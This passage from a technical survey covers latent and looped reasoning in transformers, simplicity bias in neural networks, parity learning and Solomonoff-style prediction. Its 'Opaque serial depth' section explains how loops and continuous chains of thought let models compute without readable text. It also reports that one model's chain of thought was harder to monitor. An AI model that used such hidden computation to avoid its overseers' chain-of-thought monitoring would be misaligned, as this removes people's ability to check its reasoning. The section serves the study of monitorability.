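*Latent reasoning* can also proceed along the sequence. In *continuous chain of thought*, the model feeds its last layer's output vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each step adds a position, as in a written chain, but the position holds a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. For the small language model GPT-2, this vector has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each, whereas a token from its vocabulary encodes at most 16 bits.

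The standard example of reasoning in hidden states is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024. Choosing a token is a discrete step that blocks training gradients, so removing that step lets gradients flow back through the whole chain. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous ones in stages, beginning with the first step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

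| Method | Grade-school maths | Search through a web of invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Coconut used about a third as many tokens on both tasks. Hao and colleagues attribute its lead in the search task to the vector, which can keep several branches open at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. The maths result suggests that the extra bits don't always help. Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from, much as Pfau and colleagues' models needed written chains before they could use dots.

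### Folding many steps into one token

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) show how much of a long Turing machine simulation could move from written tokens into a loop. Their October 2026 proof builds on an earlier one by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang, who replaced the machine's tape with a set of queues.

At every step, each queue loses the symbol at its front and gains a new one at its rear. If a queue holds seven symbols, numbered from 0 in order of entry, then when symbol 10 has just entered, the front is symbol 4, six places earlier. An attention head can therefore find the front by looking a fixed distance back. It doesn't have to search for the latest visit to a tape cell, as it does in the simulations described earlier, so the number of digits can stay constant however long the run lasts.

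Without a loop, the transformer writes one token per queue step. Zhou and Lu let it carry out $L$ queue steps per token, one in each iteration of the loop. With $L=3$, the network holds the symbols in this arrangement:

| Token position | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Attention in a given iteration can read only what the same iteration stored at earlier positions, which means its own column. After symbol 10 enters, the network must read symbol 4, which is in the same column, two rows up. The columns match because the distance of six places is a multiple of three, just as a date 14 days ago falls in the same column of a calendar. With a queue of six symbols, the network would have to read symbol 5, which is in the wrong column. Zhou and Lu therefore adjust every queue so that its length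 minus one is a multiple of $L$.

At position 3 the vector starts with symbol 9. Iteration 0 fetches symbol 3 and computes symbol 10, iteration 1 fetches symbol 4 and computes symbol 11, and iteration 2 fetches symbol 5 and computes symbol 12, which becomes part of the next token. Each token also contains the machine's current state. The text includes symbols 6, 9, 12 and so on, but not symbols 10 and 11.

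Suppose a machine runs for $t$ steps on $s$ tape cells. Li and Wang's simulation needs on the order of $s^{1/k}$ queue steps for each machine step, where the designer fixes the whole number $k$ in advance. A larger $k$ requires more attention heads. The loop count $L$ may grow up to the order of $s^{1/k}$. The next table uses a million cells and $k=2$, and omits constant factors.

| Resource | Order of growth | $L=1$ | $L=1000$ |
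|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per machine step | $s^{1/k}/L$ | 1,000 | 1 |
| Context window | $s/L$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of the block per machine step | $s^{1/k}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Symbols stored in the attention cache | $s$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The loop shrinks the written record and the window by a factor of $L$, but the sequential work and total memory stay the same. A model can therefore do a lot of computation even when its chain of thought is short.

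The construction also works with softmax attention. Each head gives the right position a score 256 higher than any other, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds $e^{-256}$, about $10^{-111}$, to zero. All the weight then falls on one position, whatever the length of the window. The dilution bound of Qiao and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes exact arithmetic. The software must subtract the highest score before exponentiating and let tiny values become exactly zero.

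The weights depend on the machine but not on the input length or on $L$, while the positional encoding and the loop count have to match the amount of tape. The proof also assumes that the cache already holds the input, with each symbol in the right column, and Zhou and Lu do not show that reading a prompt would put it there.

The paper reports no trained models or experiments, so it is evidence only about expressive power. It conjectures that such computations may be hard to learn from text, since next-token prediction corrects only the state at the end of each loop and gives no direct signal about the $L-1$ states inside it. The 3.5-billion-weight looped model's poor maths results without written steps fit this conjecture, but they could have other explanations.

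### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Loops have had their clearest practical success in very small networks trained on a single kind of puzzle. Sapient Intelligence's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), released in June 2025, has 27 million weights and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text. Its fast recurrent module takes several steps for each step of its slow one. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds, and training corrects the answer after every round. HRM solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

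ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC tests, examined HRM in August 2025. On its hidden puzzles HRM scored 32%. The analysts then changed one component at a time to see which of them mattered:

- Replacing the two-speed hierarchy with a plain transformer of similar size made little difference.
- The outer loop mattered a great deal. Going from one round to two added 13 percentage points on the public puzzles, and eight rounds doubled the score. A network trained with many rounds did better even when it used only one round at test time.
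- Altered copies of the training puzzles, such as rotated or recoloured ones, were essential, although 300 copies of each did nearly as well as the 1,000 in the original recipe.

The analysts also pointed out that HRM learns a separate vector for each puzzle. It therefore has to train on a puzzle's worked examples before it can attempt that puzzle. A large language model doesn't need this training if the examples are in its prompt. HRM's score measures what a small network can learn from a puzzle's examples, so it is hard to compare with that of a general-purpose model.

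In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed the hierarchy in the *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million weights. The model keeps a draft answer and a working memory. It updates the memory several times, revises the draft, and repeats. With the Sudoku settings, it performs 42 layers of computation per round and 672 over 16 rounds.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | ARC-AGI-2, public | ARC-AGI-2, hidden |
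|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 32% | 5.0% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.7% | 40% | 7.8% | 6% |

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, TRM solved 87% of the hard Sudokus, while a version with four layers and fewer repeats, at roughly the same total depth, solved only 80%. With about 1,000 training puzzles, the extra weights seem to have made it easier to overfit, and reusing fewer weights more often was the better bias. Sudoku suits this bias unusually well, because a solver can apply the same few checks to the grid until nothing changes. The training method mattered even more. When TRM estimated its gradients from only the last step of the recursion, as HRM did, it solved only 57%.

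### Opaque serial depth

Loops and continuous chains of thought allow long computations that leave no text behind, which worries people who read written chains of thought to check what a model is doing. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can perform between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are its tokens, including those of the chain of thought.

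Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth using circuits whose gates each take at most two numbers, which avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ steps, so multiplying two vectors of 4,096 entries entry by entry and summing the products has depth $1+12=13$. They define the depth of a network as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real network, so they calculate the depth of a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper bound.

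Their formulas use $L$ for the number of layers, $T$ for the number of tokens, $D$ for the length of the vectors and $T_{\text{cot}}$ for the number of latent steps.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written chain of thought | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer with continuous chain of thought | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D)$ |
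| Any model with unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a transformer, an unreadable path of computation can only go up through the $L$ layers, and it ends when the model writes a token. In a recurrent network, the path can also move along the text, which adds the text length $T$ to the path's maximum length. In a continuous chain of thought, the path returns from the last layer to the first at each of the $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps, so its maximum length grows with the product $L \cdot T_{\text{cot}}$.

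Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain bounds of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, each at its maximum text length. The larger model's bound is $11322+20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the text length, so doubling the length adds only 20. If the same model reasoned in 1,000 latent steps, the bound would exceed 11 million.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the measure and works out more cases. Looping a whole network $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$. The paper's approximate formula gives a depth of about 2,600 for a standard transformer with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Looping it ten times would give about 26,000, while no open model with written chains of thought exceeds 17,000. But 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120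 separate layers, so looping by itself need not make a model more opaque.

The depth of an unreadable path depends on what each iteration of the loop can read. In Zhou and Lu's construction, each iteration reads only its own column, so the path can pass through at most $L$ iterations before it reaches a token. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version in which different iterations share one cache. The first iteration at a new token could then read what the last iteration stored at the previous token, and the depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text, as in a continuous chain.

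The recurrent layers in hybrid models add less depth than the table suggests, because their linear updates can be combined in pairs, so the depth grows much more slowly than $T$. Sheffield and colleagues therefore class Gated DeltaNet layers as a moderate increase in depth.

### A diffusion model as a test case

A comparison from June 2026 shows that the measure depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a *text diffusion model*, which fills a block of positions with random tokens and then revises them all together over up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on both the current tokens and one vector per position, an average of token embeddings weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

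Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated DiffusionGemma's depth for both cases. If nobody can read the vectors, the longest path runs through all 48 steps and the bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If the vectors are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the higher bound is about three times too large for typical use.

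To find out which case applies, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to the eight most probable tokens, or to those with a probability above 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on their coding, mathematics and science tests. With the 3% threshold, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text in the same or a nearby position. This is good evidence that this model's vectors carry little hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues still count them as unreadable and expect this kind of inspection to become less effective in larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning on final answers, could make the vectors more opaque.

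### What an upper bound leaves open

A bound on depth limits what a model could compute without writing out steps, but it doesn't measure how much of that capacity the model uses. Most of the 11,662 steps in the largest Gemma 3 model are additions inside matrix products, which are much simpler than a step of reasoning. The 3.5-billion-weight looped model could use 132 layers and still did badly at maths without written steps. A low bound is therefore more informative than a high one, because it rules out long hidden computations.

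Comparisons between these numbers can also mislead. A free tool from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives results for Gemma 3 about 28% higher than their hand calculations, because it follows the code as written. Using this tool, they found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But they compared a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model on a 512-token text with a 48-layer Gemma 3 model at its maximum text length. In later calculations by Engels and colleagues, Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model has a depth of 21,235, against 13,750 for the larger ordinary model. Sheffield and colleagues report a similar problem with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high figure they attribute to a long series of very small calculations.

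Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions that they had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. These results are lower bounds on what models can do without writing, since a better prompt or a more suitable task might improve their performance.

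These distinctions became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a looped transformer. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes the loop as covering part of the network and saving computing power. Several safety researchers told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the method. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the use of recurrence and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

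Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation in the same way as using a larger model with more layers, and does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought. Pachocki's figure, if accurate, rules out anything like a continuous chain of hundreds of steps, but not a smaller change. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, but the cause is unclear.

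## Which solutions training finds

The looped model with 3.5 billion weights apparently never learned to do school mathematics inside its loop, so training does not necessarily find a solution that the architecture can represent. The best-studied influence on which solution training finds is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a network and its training to arrive at simple functions among those that fit the data.

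### Drawing weights at random

Researchers can measure part of this bias without training a network. They give it random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times with new weights. An unbiased architecture would compute every function equally often.

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis chose neural network parameters at random and recorded which functions the networks computed, using functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. Simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of this bias to see how much it matters.

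With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of weights for a feed-forward network with ten layers of 40 units. They wrote out each function as a list of its 128 answers and ran a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods behind ZIP files, to count the distinct patterns in the list. This count gives the complexity $K$. A list that alternates 0 and 1 has a low $K$, and an irregular list has a high one. The probability of a function $f$ then follows

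$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

Even an exponential preference for simpler functions can fail to make them more likely overall, because there are many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity is equally likely overall. If the probability falls only like $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions with $K=100$ are together 256 times as likely as those with $K=20$.

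Mingard and colleagues produced both situations with the same network. They used the tanh activation function, which makes the bias depend on how widely the random weights vary. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most draws of the weights gave complex functions.

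They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 examples perfectly. On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer errors than the other network, and a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. On very complex targets, all three did badly.

Another test capped the complexity of the functions that each learner could use. Raising the cap far above the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's errors but hardly changed those of the strongly biased network. A network can therefore represent a huge family of functions without overfitting, provided that it rarely learns the ones that generalize poorly.

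### Which components favour simplicity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of a network that create the bias. They gave small feed-forward networks two inputs, evaluated each random network on a grid of points, and drew the result as a grey-scale picture. A simple function gives smooth shading, and a complex one looks like noise. One of their measures splits the picture into waves and averages the frequencies, weighted by the strength $a_k$ of each wave:

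$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

A picture made of equal parts frequency-1 and frequency-9 waves scores 5. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compressibility, agreed closely with this one.

Networks with ReLU activations computed simple functions in virtually every draw, at any depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and with weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every network towards low complexity. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised complexity. Layer width made no difference.

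Some transformer components push toward simpler outputs and others toward more complex ones. To see the net effect, Teney and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 random weights and one random starting token, and let it write 100 tokens. Over 1,000 runs, the sequences were fairly simple on average. Replacing GPT-2's activation function, GeLU (a smoothed ReLU), with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias toward simple sequences could explain why language models tend to repeat themselves.

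They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. However, the lowest complexity isn't always best. In one task, the label depended on whether a sum of whole numbers, taken modulo $M$, was at most $M/2$. The smaller $M$ is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for $M=10$, but for $M=7$ and $M=4$ they fitted the training data and failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers scaled up the input to each activation function.

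A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. Teney and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias learned the digit best.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found a similar trade-off in OpenAI's CLIP models, which are much larger and learn from images paired with text. They measured how strongly each model responds to coarse image features compared with fine ones. Models with a stronger bias toward coarse features did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but were less resistant to small changes designed to mislead them.

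### What gradient descent and the data add

Drawing a network's weights at random shows the bias that comes from the architecture alone. The training data then rule out every function that makes an error on the examples. If only two functions remain, and random weights produce one of them 99 times as often as the other, a network chosen at random among those that fit the data would compute the more common function 99% of the time. This is Bayes' rule, where the prior is how often the architecture produces each function under random weights.

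Mingard and colleagues used the measured prior to predict how complex the functions learned in ordinary training would be. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random training examples with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. They multiplied such probabilities by the prior, and the resulting forecast matched the networks that gradient descent produced across several targets and training-set sizes. For these small networks, gradient descent therefore behaves roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data.

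Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had already found that networks with randomly drawn weights generalise well if they fit the training data. *Neural Redshift* repeats the result and shows that it depends on the architecture, since it disappears with the network that has no frequency preference. In another test, gradient descent started from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture with a preference for simple ones, and did not end at a complex solution.

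Gradient descent has biases of its own, especially in larger models that learn useful internal features. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress of language models comes from biases of the training procedure beyond the initial bias toward simplicity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one such bias in a simplified attention model without softmax. The model reads pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule and must predict the next output. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the inputs first, then the next strongest, and the error falls in separate steps.

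*Sharpness-aware minimisation* changes this schedule. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the error most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from weights where a small change would greatly increase the error. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that, early in training, the method spreads learning time more evenly over strong and weak patterns, which they describe as a weaker simplicity bias.

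The method takes a lot of computation for language models, so they tried to get the same effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a small model, identified the examples on which its error stayed high, and repeated those examples more often when training larger models. This raised the accuracy of models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights on mathematical problems by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating hard examples could help for reasons unrelated to simplicity bias, so the gain only weakly supports the explanation.

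### Compressible data and the no-free-lunch theorem

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that one general preference for simplicity can serve many fields, although the no-free-lunch theorem seems to imply that each field needs its own specially designed learner. They argue that the data in all these fields are simple in the same sense, which they measure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself.

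The theorem assumes that every labelling of the data is equally likely, and almost no labelling is compressible. A program can shorten at most $2^{-19}$ of strings, about one in 500,000, by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on random labels, no model of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing once the data set is large enough. Learning is therefore impossible in nearly all the cases the theorem averages over.

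Goldblum and colleagues then use trained models as compressors to show that the labels in real data sets are compressible. If a model gives the correct yes-or-no label a probability of 0.9, a code can store that label in $-\log_2 0.9\approx0.15$ bits instead of one. The model must be stored too, but if it compresses to 50,000 bits, the savings exceed its size after about 59,000 examples. So if a model beats guessing on enough data, the labels must have structure. Goldblum and colleagues found such savings on image data sets and on most of the tabular data sets they tried.

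Compressibility also limits how far a model can overfit. Let $\hat R$ be a classifier's error rate on $n$ training examples, $R$ its error rate on new data and $K$ its complexity in bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits and learns from a million examples, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points with 99% probability. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a very large network can still have a small gap if the function it learns is simple.

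As a hard test of generality, Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks on tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, with each row arranged as a small image. The networks' preference for nearby inputs is meaningless for this data, but they still performed well, and the formula accounted for most of their performance.

Language models showed the same preference for simplicity. The researchers measured the complexity of a number sequence by the length of the shortest arithmetic expression that generates it, such as $(2+i)\times i$ for 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with this length, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, but GPT-2 with random weights also produced simple sequences exponentially more often.

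The argument is a good answer to the claim that every field needs its own learner, but a weaker description of transformers' inductive bias, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms.

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, study this limit for transformers whose layers are infinitely wide and can represent almost anything. They ask whether such a model, after training on small problems, needs only a few extra examples to handle larger ones. They prove that it cannot do so for tasks whose running time grows faster than about the cube of the problem size, or the square under a further assumption. In their experiments, trained transformers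 could do this for sorting, matching short strings and the lookup that induction heads perform. The transformers failed on parsing, as the theorem predicts, and also on finding shortest paths, a failure the theorem does not predict.

### Learned curves in place of softmax and GeLU

If only a general preference for simplicity mattered, architecture changes that help on one simple task should help on others too. Experiments by Teney and colleagues in 2026 test this by letting training reshape a transformer's nonlinear functions. Each new function is a curve made of straight segments between movable points. One replaces GeLU in the feed-forward layers, and another replaces the exponential that attention uses to compare queries and keys.

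The researchers first trained the weights and the curves together, but on separate parts of the data, so that the curves would not merely compensate for the quirks of particular weights. For the algorithmic tasks, eight networks with different random starts shared the same curves. The researchers then froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch, so any improvement must come from the architecture. They averaged the results over six random starts.

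They used eight small tasks:

| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Memorise | Recall the number that belongs to each pair of numbers from 1 to 32 |
| Parentheses | Decide whether a string of brackets is balanced |
| Modular addition | Add two numbers modulo 97 |
| Haystack | Find the first earlier occurrence of a marker and return the symbol after it |
| Addition | Add two four-digit numbers |
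| Reversed addition | Do the same with the digits written backwards |
| Copy | Repeat the input |
| Nested arithmetic | Evaluate up to three operations modulo 7 |

The new architectures learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the standard transformer, even though the transformer used the highest learning rate that kept its training stable. On some tasks, they also lost less accuracy when the researchers made the networks narrower. A network that suits the task apparently needs fewer weights to express the solution.

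The few gains that carried over to other tasks mostly did so between closely related tasks, such as the two kinds of addition. Every task on the list except memorising has a short program, so a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity would help with all of those. Low complexity is evidently too coarse a description of what makes a function easy for a particular network to learn.

The small, transferable gains came from tests on seven data sets of stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code. On simple children's stories, accuracy at predicting the next token changed by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, with the largest gains in the widest networks. Nearly all the benefit came from the feed-forward layers, where the learned curves looked like short bursts of a sine wave. Replacing the softmax at best matched the standard design, and curves that started as an exact softmax hardly changed.

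These results support Goldblum and colleagues' claim for language, where one design comes close to the best on very different material, but count against extending it to exact algorithms. The study does not show that the conflict between tasks is unavoidable, since each set of curves was optimised for one narrow task and none for several at once. Teney and colleagues also note that they could not represent some designs, including the gated feed-forward layers common in current models. Their networks were far smaller than commercial ones, and the differences between architectures may vanish with more data.

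### Why parity is hard to learn

A transformer can represent parity at any given length, yet ordinary training rarely finds a solution for long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\}.$$

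For strings of three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority has 1.5, because no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings. A function that returns the first bit has 1. For strings of $n$ bits, the average sensitivity of parity is $n$, that of majority grows like $\sqrt n$, and that of the first-bit function stays at 1.

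Because attention dilutes single tokens, one flipped bit in a long string barely moves the result. To react to it, the network must magnify a tiny difference. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, and dividing by a very small spread enlarges whatever is left. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{Blowup}^2\big]\ge\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

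where Blowup measures this magnification over all layers, $C$ grows with the size of the weights, and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit it stays small.

Magnification makes the solution fragile. The spread has to be almost zero, and a slight change in the weights increases it, which reduces the magnification sharply. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a very small distance in a random direction. With outputs of $+1$ and $-1$ and vectors much longer than the number of layers, they prove that sharpness on long inputs is at least about $\mathrm{as}_n(f)/n$. For parity this ratio is 1, which equals the squared error of a network that always outputs 0.

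The weights that compute parity therefore occupy tiny, isolated regions of weight space, which random draws almost never hit and training has difficulty finding. The theorem also implies that a network with almost the right weights will fail once strings are long enough. Functions of a few hidden bits, such as the three-bit parities that Edelman and colleagues trained transformers to compute, avoid this problem because their average sensitivity is low.

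Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the solutions rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for returning the first bit. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error dropped to zero. They also trained networks on part of the truth table of a random ten-bit function. The networks' completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the corresponding solutions were flatter.

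Writing out the running parities keeps the sensitivity of each step constant, and with this method sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Proofs that a single forward pass can represent parity do not explain this benefit of chain of thought.

The theory covers only inputs that grow without bound and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. A bias towards low sensitivity also helps only when the task itself has low sensitivity.

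### Parity with wrong labels

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compared transformers with plain feed-forward networks in a large set of experiments. Each input was a string of $d$ bits, and the label was the parity of a hidden half of them. In some data sets, a fixed share of the labels was wrong. With 18 bits there are 48,620 possible halves, and as with the three-bit parities, the difficulty lies in searching through them.

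With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reliably learned parities on strings of 16 bits. Those examples cover about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, so many irregular functions also fit them, but training found the parity rule in both networks. With ten times as much data, the feed-forward network reached 22 bits, while the transformer got worse when the number of training steps stayed the same.

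The next table gives the transformer's accuracy in percent on 18-bit strings with correct labels. In the "scaled" columns, the number of training steps grows with the amount of data, so the model sees each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps, training data | 10,000 steps, new data | Scaled, training data | Scaled, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
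| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

When given few examples, the transformer memorised them. With 80,000 examples and only 10,000 training steps, it could not even fit its training data, but with 100,000 steps it learned the rule perfectly. More varied data slowed learning without changing what the model could eventually learn. With 8,000 examples both settings use 10,000 steps, so the gap between 75.7 and 70.5 gives some idea of the variation between runs. Paren also found that using only a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training worked better than adding the rest earlier.

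The ranking changed when some labels were wrong. The transformer tended to learn the parity rule and ignore the wrong labels, whereas the feed-forward network often memorised them. As the hidden parities became larger, the transformer fell behind the feed-forward network. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, however, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and only its training included weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage memorisation. These may account for some of its resistance to wrong labels. Paren presents the experiments as a study of the two kinds of model under particular settings, not as a contest.

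### A bias learned from random programs

Training data can also supply a preference that the architecture lacks. A network trained on many different small problems learns which kinds of rule tend to occur and favours them on new problems. Training on data generated by short programs could in principle produce the bias that Ebtekar and colleagues recommend, towards functions with short programs.

The ideal version of this is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program whose output starts with the observed sequence $x$ and gives a program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

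$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine. Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0101… forever and a 25-bit program prints the same first symbols but then something else. The shorter program has $2^{15}=32{,}768$ times the weight, so the method gives a high probability to the pattern continuing. If a program of $N$ bits generates the data, the method makes fewer than about $N$ mistakes in total. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them run forever.

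In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate the Solomonoff mixture. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for a limited number of steps, and had the networks learn to predict the next symbol of the output. They prove that a network's predictions approach the mixture as the amount of data and the limits on the programs grow, provided the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. Drawing programs from a more selective distribution gave 137 times as many interesting programs, and they prove that the method remains universal with this change.

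Larger networks predicted better. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that large transformers trained on program outputs transferred what they learned to other prediction tasks, and they take this as a sign that the models learned reusable general patterns. A large transformer and a large recurrent network also both matched the best possible predictor on 256-symbol sequences from a separate family of random sources, for which that predictor is known.

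Peter Bloem extended the approach to real data in 2025. Models trained only on sequences produced by repeated random computation could predict several unfamiliar kinds of data from context, and larger models did so better. When Bloem then trained the models further on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than models that had not first been trained on the random sequences.

According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), the transformers in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments were often the best models at lengths up to those in training but, despite their acquired bias, often the worst at longer ones. The paper suggests that their fixed positional encodings may be the cause, since the networks had never been trained on the encodings for positions after 256.

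## Reasoning over problems longer than those in training

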